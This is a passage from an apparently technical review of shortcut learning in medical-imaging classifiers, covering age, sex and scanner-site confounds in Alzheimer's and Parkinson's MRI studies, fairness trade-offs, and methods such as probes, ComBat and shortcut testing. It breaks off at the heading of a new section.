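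They repeated the experiment comparing people aged 73 or younger with people over 73, instead of men with women. This time the classifiers were sometimes more accurate for the group more common in training. Changing the training set from no younger people to only younger people raised the logistic regression's accuracy for younger people by about 7 percentage points when it distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. The same change raised the network's accuracy for younger people with mild impairment by about 8 points. Most of the other effects were not significant.

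The two groups of researchers asked different questions. Petersen and colleagues changed how many women were in the training set, but not the share of people who were ill. Sex can't help to predict the diagnosis when everyone in the training set is a woman, or when the men and women in it are equally likely to be ill. In the worked example, if 90% of the training set were old but half of each age group were ill, age would have a weight of zero and the best classifier would use only the marker.

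Their experiment therefore tests whether a classifier trained mostly on one sex also works for the other. It doesn't test whether a network would use sex as a shortcut, because using sex would not have lowered the training error. Achara and colleagues' experiments do test this, but the researchers created the imbalance themselves, so the results don't show how often networks learn the shortcut from ordinary training data.

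Counting the men and women in a dataset is therefore not enough to show whether it encourages a shortcut. The follow-up study's 320 people, 176 women and 144 men, were reasonably balanced by sex overall but not within each diagnosis. Conversely, a training set with very few women may offer no sex shortcut, although it could still produce a classifier that works badly for women.

Neither group tested what happens when age predicts the diagnosis. Achara and colleagues kept the proportions of younger and older people similar across their training and test sets, and Petersen and colleagues used the same design for age as for sex. The brain evidence from these studies is about sex, so we can only infer that age would behave the same way.

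### How strong the link is in ordinary data

The link between sex and diagnosis is much weaker in ADNI itself than in the biased versions. In the sample from which Petersen and colleagues drew their training sets, men made up 54% of the patients and 44% of the healthy people. Calling every man ill and every woman healthy would give a balanced accuracy of only 55%. In the terms of the worked example, being a man has a weight of about 0.2 here, compared with 3.8 in the follow-up study's biased training set. A weight of 0.2 can change the diagnosis only when the other evidence is almost evenly balanced.

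The strength of the scanner's magnet predicted who was a patient better than sex did. A 1.5-tesla scanner produced the images for 52% of the patients and 34% of the healthy people, so a rule based on magnet strength alone would have a balanced accuracy of 59%. Sex may therefore not be the most important shortcut in a dataset like this, even though researchers chose to study it.

*Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis* found similar evidence in an experiment on Parkinson's disease that used brain scans from nine sites. Removing information about the site lowered a classifier's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing information about sex had very little effect. Removing the site information may also have removed real signs of disease, which could explain some of the drop, but the result suggests that the classifier relied more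 on where a scan came from than on the patient's sex.

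## What goes wrong across patient groups and cohorts

A classifier that relies on age or sex can make more mistakes for some patient groups than for others. It can also lose accuracy on a new cohort with a different mix of ages, sexes or scanners. Neither failure proves that the classifier uses a shortcut, because both can have other causes.

A single accuracy figure hides both problems because it is an average over groups:

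overall accuracy = Σ (share of the cohort in each group × accuracy in that group)

In the earlier example, the classifier that followed age was always wrong about young patients and old controls. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 50% only because these people made up half of the new cohort instead of a fifth. A new scanner could also lower the accuracy within each group, and nobody could predict this from the training cohort.

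### Better detection in women than in men

Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues tested whether a classifier works equally well for both sexes when its training data are balanced (*Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, 2023). They started with 573 people from ADNI who were either healthy or had Alzheimer's disease. Within each diagnosis and five-year age band, they randomly dropped people until there were as many women as men. For each sex, this left 153 healthy people and 63 patients.

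They trained a small convolutional network on 306 of these 432 people, and used 63 to decide when to stop training and 63 as a test set. They repeated the balancing and splitting ten times and trained five networks on each split. The averages over all 50 networks were:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (patients identified) | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Specificity (healthy people cleared) | 91.4% | 87.0% |
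| Balanced accuracy | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.862 |

The networks missed 29% of the men with Alzheimer's disease but only 16% of the women. Balanced accuracy for both sexes together, about 83%, does not show this difference.

Klingenberg and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.000002 for the gap in balanced accuracy, but their test treats the 50 networks as independent, and the same people appear in many of the training and test sets. If we count each of the 432 people once, the gap is about twice its standard error. The gap is probably real, but much less certain than the reported p-value would imply.

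A sex shortcut is an unlikely explanation, because the women and men in the training data were equally likely to be ill. Age would have helped the classifier only a little, since the patients were on average less than two years older than the healthy people of the same sex.

The cut-off doesn't explain the gap either, because the AUROC was also higher for women. Disease stage, at least as measured by cognitive tests, doesn't explain it, since men and women with Alzheimer's disease had almost the same average scores on two standard measures of severity. On a third, the men did slightly worse in some of the splits, which should have made their disease easier to detect.

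Klingenberg and colleagues also looked at which parts of the brain the networks used, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output score among the points of the scan according to how much each contributed. For both sexes, the networks relied heavily on the hippocampus and nearby regions, and much less on the motor cortex, which Alzheimer's disease damages late. This pattern is weak evidence against a shortcut, because ordinary ageing also shrinks the hippocampus. The contributions of individual regions varied 10% to 30% more among male patients than among female patients.

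That variation suggests a real difference in anatomy. Klingenberg and colleagues cite research in which a form of Alzheimer's disease that largely spares the hippocampus was more common in men. A network that has learned the typical pattern of damage would miss more of these patients.

They also suggest that men can tolerate more brain damage before they have symptoms, so some of the men labelled healthy may have had early Alzheimer's disease. This could explain why the networks wrongly flagged more healthy men, but not why they missed more male patients. If men tolerate more damage, their brains should look worse than women's at diagnosis.

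The evidence, though indirect, therefore suggests that the disease looks different in men and women, rather than that the classifier used a sex shortcut or that the disease was at different stages. Klingenberg and colleagues did not compare levels of amyloid or tau, another protein that builds up in the disease, and they tested one type of network on one cohort. They also don't report whether the men and women came from different sites, so differences between sites might have contributed. Still, the result suggests that balancing a dataset by age and sex doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

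### Sex differences in other machine-learning studies

*Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease* (Massoumzadeh, Tiemann Powles et al., 2026) reviewed 120 neuroimaging studies published between 2004 and 2024. Machine learning was a key method in 29 of them. Of these 29, 21 used MRI, 17 used the APOE4 gene variant, and only three found no effect of sex.

The other 26 of the 29 studies did not all find unequal errors. Some of the 29 tested whether an existing model was fair to both sexes, while others used sex as an input to a new model. For example, the review cites a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease before symptoms appear, in which sex was the second most important predictor, after APOE4. That ranking measures how much sex helps predict the disease, not whether the model makes more mistakes for men or women. Massoumzadeh and colleagues do report that current models' sensitivity differs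 between the sexes, particularly when people progress from normal cognition to mild impairment.

The proportion of 26 out of 29 is probably too high an estimate for the whole field. The review included only studies that analysed sex as a predictor, and Massoumzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who find no difference may not report the analysis.

Performance gaps between the sexes can also depend on the metric. *Explainable machine learning for predicting longitudinal dementia status* (2026) tested one classifier on 15 women and 15 men. Recall was higher for women (72.5% versus 58.8%), but AUROC was higher for men (about 0.89 versus 0.83). With so few people, neither gap is reliable.

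### Moving a classifier to another cohort

In *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning*, Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network and a support vector machine on maps of the grey matter at each point in the brain, using 336 patients and 520 controls from ADNI. A support vector machine is an older method that looks for the best flat boundary between two groups.

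Bron and colleagues then applied the classifiers to people from Dutch memory clinics. The controls there were people who had gone to a clinic with memory complaints but did not have measurable impairment. The classifiers also had to predict which people with mild impairment would later develop dementia. The AUROCs were:

| Task | Classifier | ADNI | Dutch clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or control | Support vector machine | 0.94 | 0.90 |
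| | Convolutional network | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Mild impairment: progressing or not | Support vector machine | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| | Convolutional network | 0.74 | 0.70 |

These drops are modest, but the cohorts' ages make the Alzheimer's results hard to interpret. In ADNI, patients averaged 74.9 years and controls 74.2. In the Dutch clinics, patients averaged 73.1 years and controls only 63.2. If ages are roughly normally distributed, age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.53 in ADNI and 0.76 in the Dutch clinics.

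Hwang and colleagues found that a score based on brain shrinkage tends to rise with age even among healthy people. The younger Dutch controls were therefore probably easier to tell from patients, and the classifiers may have lost more of their ability to detect the disease than the AUROC suggests.

The link between sex and diagnosis also changed direction. In ADNI, 55% of patients and 48% of controls were men, compared with 47% of patients and 67% of controls in the Dutch clinics. Any reliance on sex would have lowered the Dutch scores. Bron and colleagues mention several other possible causes of the fall, including scanner settings and each study's admission rules. They note that studies with much larger falls also described larger differences in how the cohorts selected and diagnosed people.

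A classifier can lose accuracy in a new cohort even if it works equally well for every age group in the old one. *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* (2026) evaluated a network that predicts sex. In UK Biobank, its AUROC was 1.00 for people in their forties, fifties and sixties. In three other datasets, it was between 0.83 and 0.93, with no consistent trend by age. Comparing error rates within the training cohort would not have revealed this drop.

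In *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI* (2026), a model trained on OASIS-1 scored about as well on OASIS-2, a later collection from a different scanner, with an AUROC of 0.745 on the first and 0.748 on the second. But OASIS-2 provided only 13 patients, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 0.87, so the study could easily have missed a substantial fall.

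### Pooling cohorts ties age and sex to the scanner

Training on several cohorts at once might seem to solve the problem, because the network sees more kinds of people and scanners. But each study recruits particular people and scans them on particular machines. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2021), in *Detect and correct bias in multi-site neuroimaging datasets*, pooled scans of 35,320 people from 17 datasets. Five of them show how much the datasets differ:

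| Dataset | Average age | Men | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE I (autism) | 17.1 | 85% | 48% |
| HCP (healthy adults) | 28.8 | 46% | 0% |
| PPMI (Parkinson's disease) | 61.2 | 63% | 73% |
| UK Biobank (general health) | 62.8 | 48% | 13% |
| ADNI (Alzheimer's disease) | 73.6 | 55% | 68% |

Suppose researchers add HCP to PPMI to get more healthy controls for a Parkinson's classifier. A rule that called everyone in PPMI ill and everyone in HCP healthy would have a balanced accuracy of 96%. A network could apply this rule by detecting either age or the scanner.

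Wachinger and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which dataset each person came from, using only the volumes and thicknesses of 125 brain regions. They reduced the two largest datasets to about 1,500 people each and excluded people who were ill, so that disease couldn't reveal the dataset. The classifier was right 71.5% of the time, compared with at most 7.8% by chance. A similar classifier given only each person's age and sex was right 37.9% of the time. Age and sex therefore explain part of the result, and the rest probably comes from scanners and from other differences in recruitment.

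They then tried to remove the differences with ComBat, a harmonisation method that estimates how each site shifts and stretches a measurement and reverses both effects:

harmonised value = (Y − α − βk − γ) / δ + α + βk

Y is the original measurement and α is its overall average. γ is how much the site shifts the measurements, and δ is how much it stretches them. βk is the expected effect of the person's age and sex, which the formula adds back at the end.

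Without the βk term, ComBat reduced the program's accuracy on volumes alone from 69% to 42%. But it also removed almost all of the correlation between age and the size of the ventricles and hippocampus. Sites with older people have larger ventricles on average, and ComBat treated that difference as an effect of the site. Including age and sex preserved the correlation but left accuracy at 50%. Wachinger and colleagues reduced accuracy to 45% by also removing the main pattern of variation shared by all the measurements. This is still above the 37.9% that age and sex alone can explain.

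### Recognising the site from a whole scan

Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, ran a similar test with a convolutional network and whole scans. They had scans of 867 people with Parkinson's disease and 1,013 healthy people from 41 sites, and trained the network to name the site from three versions of each scan:

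- From ordinary T1-weighted scans, it was right 85% of the time.
- From scans whose brightness values they had adjusted to match a reference brain, it was also right 85% of the time.
- From deformation maps, it was right 54% of the time. These maps record how much each part of the brain must grow or shrink to fit a standard brain, and contain no brightness values.

When people were divided at random into ten artificial sites, accuracy was about 10%, the level of chance. So the network was detecting real differences between the original sites, and matching the brightness values alone did not remove them.

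Some of those differences were between the people scanned. With deformation maps, the network correctly identified the site for 74% of healthy people but 32% of patients, and for 60% of people aged 60 or over but 36% of younger people. In a statistical analysis, disease status and scanner type contributed to the accuracy of all three networks, and age contributed when the network used deformation maps. Errors in aligning each brain to the standard brain may also differ between sites.

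### Is the disease classifier a concealed site classifier?

A network that can learn to recognise the site might still ignore it when making a diagnosis. In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024) therefore examined a network they had trained on the same scans to detect Parkinson's disease, with 74% accuracy. They froze all but the last layer, which they replaced with probes for sex, scanner and site. The probes identified sex with 75% accuracy, the scanner model (out of 19) with 79% and the site (out of 41) with 71%.

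The probe predicted sex less well than its overall accuracy suggests. It recognised 92% of men but only 45% of women, and calling everyone a man would have been right 65% of the time. The proportion of men was also almost exactly the same among patients and healthy people, so sex couldn't have helped the network detect Parkinson's disease. The network's representation still contained some information about sex, so a successful probe doesn't prove that a network uses a shortcut.

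For site and scanner, they also used mediation analysis, which splits the association between the true and the predicted diagnosis into a part that runs through the site or scanner predicted by the probe and a part that doesn't. The two parts were almost equal for site, at 1.50 and 1.49. For scanner, the part that ran through the probe's prediction was smaller, at 0.73 compared with 2.00.

The analysis suggests that the network was partly a site classifier, but it may exaggerate the effect. OASIS, for example, contributed only healthy people to this collection, so if the network detects real signs of Parkinson's disease, the probe can use them to rule out OASIS. The analysis then counts some information about the disease as information about the site. Testing the network on sites that supplied no training data would have been more direct. The conclusion does fit the nine-site Parkinson's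 experiment described earlier, in which a classifier did worse without site information.

### Cues from preprocessing

Researchers can also add a cue when they prepare the scans. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) examines skull removal, a common step in which software outlines the brain and blanks out everything else. The study used 990 scans of patients and 990 of healthy people from ADNI, matched on age and sex. Accuracy was 71% with the skull in place and 82% without it.

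Tinauer and colleagues then turned the skull-stripped scans into black-and-white images, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. Accuracy was still 78% to 82%, depending on the brightness threshold. They conclude that the networks relied mainly on volume and shape, especially the brain outline drawn by the software. That outline partly reflects the disease, since Alzheimer's shrinks the brain.

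The benefit of removing the skull almost disappeared when the networks were tested on patients and healthy people from two Austrian studies. Accuracy fell from 82% to 73% on images with the skull removed, but was still 72% on images with the skull left in. Two of the three networks trained on skull-stripped black-and-white images fell to 58% and 52%. After skull removal, brain volumes in the Austrian scans also differed systematically from those in ADNI, which may explain why a network that relied on the brain's outline did worse.

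## What a correction should achieve and how to test it

If old people in a cohort are ill more often than young people, even a correct list of diagnoses contains information about age, so a correction for age need not remove all such information from a representation. The cohort in the worked example had 500 old people, 400 of them ill, and 500 young people, 100 of them ill. Someone who saw only the diagnoses and guessed that everyone ill was old and everyone healthy was young would be right 80% of the time.

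### Marginal and conditional independence

Let Z be the representation, A the age group and Y the diagnosis. Marginal independence means that the representations of old and young people have the same distribution across the whole cohort:

P(Z | A = old) = P(Z | A = young)

Conditional independence requires this only among people with the same diagnosis y:

P(Z | A = old, Y = y) = P(Z | A = young, Y = y)

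The prediction head receives only Z, so its output has the same property. Under marginal independence, the classifier must flag the same share of old and young people as ill, which fairness researchers call demographic parity. Under conditional independence, it must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both age groups, which they call equalised odds or separation.

A perfect classifier flags every ill person and no healthy person, whatever their age, so it satisfies conditional independence. But if 80% of old people and 20% of young people are ill, it flags old people more often, which violates marginal independence.

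Suppose we force the classifier to flag the same share q of each group. Its error rate is then at least the difference between q and 80% among old people, and at least the difference between q and 20% among young people. The two error rates add up to at least 60%, whatever q is. The groups are the same size, so the classifier gets at least 30% of the cohort wrong, and its accuracy can't exceed 70%. If it flags 250 people in each group, for example, it misses at least 150 ill old people and wrongly flags at least 150 healthy young people.

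Marginal independence even rules out a classifier that ignores age. In the worked example, a classifier that used only the disease marker was right 75% of the time, above the 70% limit. It flagged 65% of the old people and 35% of the young because more of the old people were ill.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general version. For any classifier that flags two groups at the same rate:

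error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ | share ill in group 1 − share ill in group 2 |

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the difference or more. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the groups, so overall accuracy can be high even when a small group has a high error rate. If 90% of the cohort were old, a classifier that flagged 80% of each group could be 94% accurate overall while misdiagnosing 60% of the young people.

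If the flagging rates are only approximately equal, the bound falls by the remaining difference between them. Zhao and Gordon illustrated the trade-off with US census records, predicting whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, which 31% of the men and 11% of the women did. They trained the network against a second network that predicted gender. At the strongest setting, the gap between the rates at which the classifier predicted a high income for men and women fell from 19 percentage points to 3, and the overall error rose from 15.7% to 20.1%. A weaker setting achieved nearly the same reduction with an error of only 16.6%. The bound gives the minimum error, but the actual error also depends on the training. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) estimates the best achievable trade-off numerically on non-medical data, so that particular methods can be compared with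 it.

If age and diagnosis are unrelated in the cohort, the bound is zero, and conditional independence implies marginal independence. The choice between conditional and marginal independence matters when age and diagnosis are correlated, which is also when a classifier is likely to need correcting.

Strict conditional independence can also remove some signs of disease. The hippocampus shrinks with age in healthy people, so a representation that contained its raw volume would fail the condition, and an encoder would have to adjust the volume for age. But if older patients tend to be at a later stage of the disease, the damage itself differs by age among people with the same label, and the encoder would have to remove that difference too.

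### Whether to remove age at all

Jones and colleagues argued that removing a real risk factor discards useful information. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) take a similar position in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They consider marginal independence the wrong aim for age in chest X-rays, because ageing may cause many of the conditions the classifier has to detect. They call an effect of age a shortcut only if it makes the classifier less fair without considerably improving its performance.

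However, Brown and colleagues see risks in using age. A network can give too much weight to a real risk factor and too little to the visible signs of disease, which is bad for patients whose age is unusual for their disease. The link between age and disease may also be weaker in the hospital where the model is used than in the training data. For attributes with no known connection to the disease, they think marginal independence may be the better aim.

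Giving age to the model openly avoids some of this conflict. If the evidence from the scan satisfies conditional independence, Bayes' theorem lets us add it to what we know from age:

log-odds of illness = log-odds for people of that age + evidence from the scan

In the worked example, a young person with the marker had a 43% chance of illness. At a clinic where half of the young people are ill, the age term is zero and the chance rises to 75%. The clinic can change the age term without retraining the part of the model that reads the scan, which is much harder with a network that has mixed age into its representation. But the clinic needs a reliable estimate of how common the disease is at each age among its own patients.

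A doctor would need to consider age even if a classifier had the same error rates for old and young patients. In the original cohort, a person flagged by the marker-only classifier has a 92% chance of being ill if they are old and a 43% chance if they are young. Zhao and Gordon cite a proof that when a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect classifier can't have equal error rates in both groups and also give results that imply the same chance of illness in both.

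*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a related conflict in chest X-ray classifiers that predicted whether a scan was free of abnormalities. Networks with smaller differences in error rates between age groups tended to have larger differences in calibration (correlation −0.85). Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

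For Alzheimer's disease, conditional independence plus an explicit age term seems the better aim. It keeps the information that age provides and lets doctors see how much of a prediction comes from age and how much from the scan.

### Matched and inverted test sets

The simplest test is to evaluate the classifier on a matched subset of the test set, in which patients and healthy people have the same distribution of ages, so age can't help to tell them apart. The new cohort in the worked example was matched this way, and testing on it revealed the classifier that relied on age.

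Researchers can match the groups in a test set by leaving people out or by sampling some more than once. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) resampled the test sets of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection from a Boston hospital, so that racial groups had the same size, similar ages and the same disease rates. On the original CheXpert test set, the classifier wrongly gave a "no finding" result to 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients who should not have had one. After resampling, the figure was 20% for both. But the classifier still detected fluid around the lungs in only 72% of the Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of the White patients. The make-up of the test set seems to explain the first difference, but not the second.

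A matched subset controls only for the variables that the researchers match. Patients and healthy people of the same age may still have been scanned on different machines. Matching can't correct wrong diagnoses, and sampling the same few people repeatedly adds no information about their group. A lower score on the matched subset shows that age contributed to the original score. That doesn't prove the classifier is faulty, because using age may be acceptable if the link between age and disease also exists where the hospital will use the model.

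An inverted test set, which reverses the link between age and diagnosis, makes reliance on age even easier to detect. But the score is a poor guide to performance in ordinary practice, since no real population has more dementia among the young than the old.

Testing on inverted data can also reward overcorrection. A rule that labelled every young person ill and every old person healthy would be 80% accurate on an inverted version of the worked example, better than the marker's 75%. The same rule would be only 50% accurate on a matched subset, so reporting both scores is safer. Neither test can fully distinguish a shortcut from a shortage of training examples.

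### Probes and dependence measures

Researchers can also examine the representation directly by training a probe to predict age from it. If the probe does no better than guessing on people who weren't in its training data, it has detected no usable information about age.

The probe should be run separately within each diagnosis. In the example cohort, a probe could predict age group with 80% accuracy from a representation that contained only the correct diagnosis. A probe trained on the whole cohort tests marginal independence, so this representation would fail.

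A probe may also fail because it is too simple to detect information that is still there. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed the part of each representation that a linear regression could predict from sex or race. A small neural network could still recover both from what was left, with an AUROC of 0.97 for sex and 0.91 for race.

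Dependence measures don't require training a model to predict age. Distance correlation, for example, compares every pair of people, and is high if pairs who differ more in age also tend to have more different representations. With unlimited data, it is zero only if age and the representation are independent. It is usually above zero in a small sample even when they are unrelated, so researchers need to compare it with the values they get after shuffling the ages. To test conditional independence, they have to calculate it within each diagnosis, just as they have to test a probe within each diagnosis.

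Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combine more than 20 ways of detecting such information in one software package. They define a shortcut as

I(E; A | Y) > 0

where E is the representation and I is conditional mutual information, which is zero only if E and A are independent among people with the same diagnosis. This is a broader definition than the one used here, because it doesn't require the classifier to use the information. Cajas and colleagues accept that detecting an attribute does not prove that a model relies on it.

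One study compared 13 detectors, which test whether a network's representation of an image is connected with an attribute such as age. It ran 12 of them on simulated representations that had no connection with the attribute. Three raised an alarm every time, and a fourth did so when the representation had 256 or more numbers. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms. The study then left out the three detectors that always raised an alarm and ran the other ten on real chest X-rays. Three or four of the ten flagged age on CheXpert, depending on the network, and only two did on MIMIC-CXR.

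The number of detectors that raise an alarm does not reliably indicate how strongly a network encodes an attribute. In one MIMIC-CXR representation, a probe identified sex almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.99, but only six of the 13 detectors flagged sex, and three of those six always raise an alarm. Probes missed race in the X-ray representations, although several other detectors flagged it. The package is therefore more useful for finding information that a single probe would miss than for deciding whether a classifier has a shortcut.

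### Encoded information and used information

Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for damage to the hippocampus and one for skull volume. A probe could predict sex from the skull volume. But if that number has a weight of zero in the prediction head, it doesn't affect the diagnosis.

Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary, but not sufficient, for showing that a classifier uses an attribute. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions in CheXpert, and a probe then predicted sex from its representation with an AUROC above 0.90. A network trained only on everyday photographs couldn't have learned a link between sex and lung disease, but a probe predicted sex from its representation with an AUROC above 0.90 too. For identifying Black patients, the AUROC was 0.78 for both networks and 0.67 for one with random weights.

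They then plotted the directions in which the X-ray representations varied most. The main direction separated ill from healthy patients but did not obviously separate patients by sex or race. Younger patients, however, tended to be grouped with those who had no finding. Statistical tests did find some differences by race in the classifier's output, so a weak influence that isn't visible in the plots remains possible.

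Kim and colleagues tried to measure use more directly. They took representations of 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images from six existing networks and trained simple classifiers on them to detect ten findings. They then removed the linear trace of one patient attribute at a time, retrained the classifiers, and recorded how much the AUROC fell:

| Attribute | How well a probe predicted it | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
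|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUROC 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUROC 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.77 | 0.018 |
| Age | R² 0.56 | 0.012 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to detect but made almost no difference to the diagnosis, while age was both encoded and useful. Across 24 attributes, how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the data explained about half of the variation in these falls. This fits the earlier evidence that a network is more likely to use an attribute that is correlated with the diagnosis.

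Because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers after each removal, a small fall in performance shows only that the classifiers could do without an attribute, not that the original ones ignored it. A large fall doesn't prove that they used a shortcut either, since heart failure itself causes visible changes in a chest X-ray.

Removing information about patient characteristics did not make the classifiers fairer. The average difference in AUROC between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.071 before Kim and colleagues removed information about race and 0.070 afterwards. Removing information about age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) together lowered the overall AUROC by 0.026 without narrowing the gaps between the sexes or between age groups.

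### Does the diagnosis follow the same direction as age?

DeepRepViz, a tool for brain-imaging researchers, combines a probe with a check on the prediction head. Rane, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *DeepRepViz*, calculate a Con-score for each possible confounder c:

Con-score(c) = R² × |cos θ|

R² is how much of the variation in c a linear probe can explain, and θ is the angle between the probe's weights and the prediction head's weights. If a network encodes age strongly but in a direction at right angles to the head's weights, cos θ and the Con-score are both zero. A score of 1 means that the representation contains all the information about age and that the head uses exactly the direction that encodes it.

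Rane and colleagues applied this to networks trained on brain scans of 12,000 UK Biobank participants. For a network that separated chronic alcohol users from nondrinkers, sex had the highest Con-score, 0.35, and most of the people it classified as heavy drinkers were men. For a network that predicted how quickly people completed a cognitive test called trail making, age had the highest, 0.3. Both networks predicted poorly, explaining only 2.6% and 6.6% of the variation in their targets. These are useful examples from brain MRI, but neither network diagnosed a neurological disease.

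A high Con-score doesn't show that a variable is a confounder. The variable could instead be a mediator, through which the cause has its effect, and Rane, Kim and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in their response to reviewers of the conference version that the score can't distinguish the two. For example, if alcohol shrinks the brain, a network that detects drinkers by their brain volume is using a real effect of alcohol. A low Con-score doesn't rule out confounding either, because two sets of weights at right angles can still produce correlated outputs if the numbers in the representation are correlated with each other.

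### What attribution maps can add

Attribution maps like those from Grad-CAM are most useful when a cue has its own location, such as a label at the edge of an X-ray. They are much less informative about age in brain MRI, because ageing and Alzheimer's disease affect some of the same regions. Different attribution methods can also give different maps for the same network.

OSCAR, the method from the follow-up study by Achara and colleagues, extracts more information from the maps. It correlates the region rankings of a disease classifier with those of a sex classifier, controlling for the rankings of a more balanced disease classifier.

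In the chest X-ray experiment, Achara and colleagues gradually raised the share of training images that went against the link between sex and disease from 0.5% to 40%. With ResNet50, OSCAR's corrected correlation fell from about 0.9 towards zero, and accuracy in the worst-performing group rose. The AUROC of a probe for sex barely changed, from 0.92 for the most biased classifier to 0.91 for the balanced one. In brain MRI the corresponding figures were 0.79 and 0.76. OSCAR was therefore much better than the probe at distinguishing a classifier with a shortcut from one without.

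The method needs a reasonably balanced classifier for comparison, and that classifier may have shortcuts of its own. It also needs aligned scans, and it can't improve on a misleading attribution map.

### Shortcut testing

In their method, shortcut testing, Brown and colleagues vary how much age information a network encodes and check whether its fairness changes as a result. They first applied it to networks that read chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, mainly for fluid around the lungs.

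A probe estimated patients' ages from the representations of ordinary disease classifiers with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The classifiers had therefore encoded some information about age, but far less than the images contained.

To vary how strongly the encoder represented age, Brown and colleagues attached a second prediction head to it, which estimated age. During training, each head produces a gradient, which specifies how to change the encoder's weights to reduce that head's error. They multiplied the age head's gradient by a number before it reached the encoder. A positive multiplier made the encoder represent age more strongly, while a negative one made it represent age less strongly by reversing the direction of the weight changes. They trained five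 networks with each of 25 multipliers, 125 in total.

For each network they measured:

- its AUROC for the disease
- how much age information it encoded, from the error of a fresh probe on the frozen encoder
- its unfairness with respect to age

Unfairness was measured with two logistic regressions of the classifier's result on age, one among patients with the disease and one among people without it. The score is the average of the two slopes, ignoring their signs. A score of zero means neither sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate rises or falls steadily with age. A score of 0.01 means the odds of a positive result change by about 10.5% per decade of age.

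Finally, Brown and colleagues correlated the probe's error with unfairness across the networks, excluding those with an AUROC below 0.8. A larger probe error means that a network encodes less age information, so a negative correlation means that networks that encoded less about age tended to be fairer. They take this as evidence of a shortcut.

They repeated the experiment with two altered versions of the training data. In one, they removed mainly older people without the disease and younger people with it, which widened the age gap between the groups. In the other, they removed people so that the two groups had similar ages.

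| Training data | Average age gap | AUROC of the ordinary classifiers | Correlation of probe error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | close to zero | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The test gave the expected result in each case. With the biased data, reducing the age information roughly halved the unfairness and lowered the AUROC only slightly. Balancing the data made the classifiers fairer without lowering the AUROC.

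The amount of age information a network encoded was again a poor guide to its unfairness when used on its own. Brown and colleagues compared networks from the biased and balanced experiments whose age probes had similar errors, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Unfairness corresponded to a change of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on biased data.

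They also tested for a racial shortcut in detecting an enlarged heart on CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation is positive because they measured how strongly a network encoded race by the probe's AUROC. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the ordinary ones and just as accurate.

### When a shortcut doesn't explain the unfairness

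Brown and colleagues got different results in dermatology. They tested how well a network that diagnosed skin conditions from photographs could recognise acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The ordinary networks encoded age strongly, and a probe could predict it from them with an error of 9.6 years, compared with 13.3 for guessing. They were also much worse at recognising acne in older patients, with an unfairness score of up to 0.076, equivalent to the odds of recognising it falling by about 53% per decade of age.

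Changing the amount of age information in the representation had no significant effect on unfairness (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07), even though the unfairness looks like a clear case of an age shortcut. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes: acne may look different in older people, the training data may contain too few older patients with it, or their diagnoses or photographs may be less reliable. If so, removing age from the representation wouldn't solve the problem, but collecting more examples might.

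The evidence against a shortcut is weaker than this conclusion implies, because the correlation for acne was almost as strong as the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The two results were judged differently because only the X-ray correlation was statistically significant, and the correlation needed for significance depends partly on how many networks the researchers train. The acne result is better evidence that age encoding wasn't the main cause of the unfairness than that it played no part.

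Brown and colleagues mention further limits of the test, which detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how large its effect is. It also takes a lot of compute, because it involves training many versions of the same network. It needs multipliers that change the encoding over a wide range, and enough patients of each age to measure fairness reliably. Brown and colleagues did not apply it to brain MRI, where datasets are usually much smaller and both conditions would be harder to meet.

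### Why probes are still worth running

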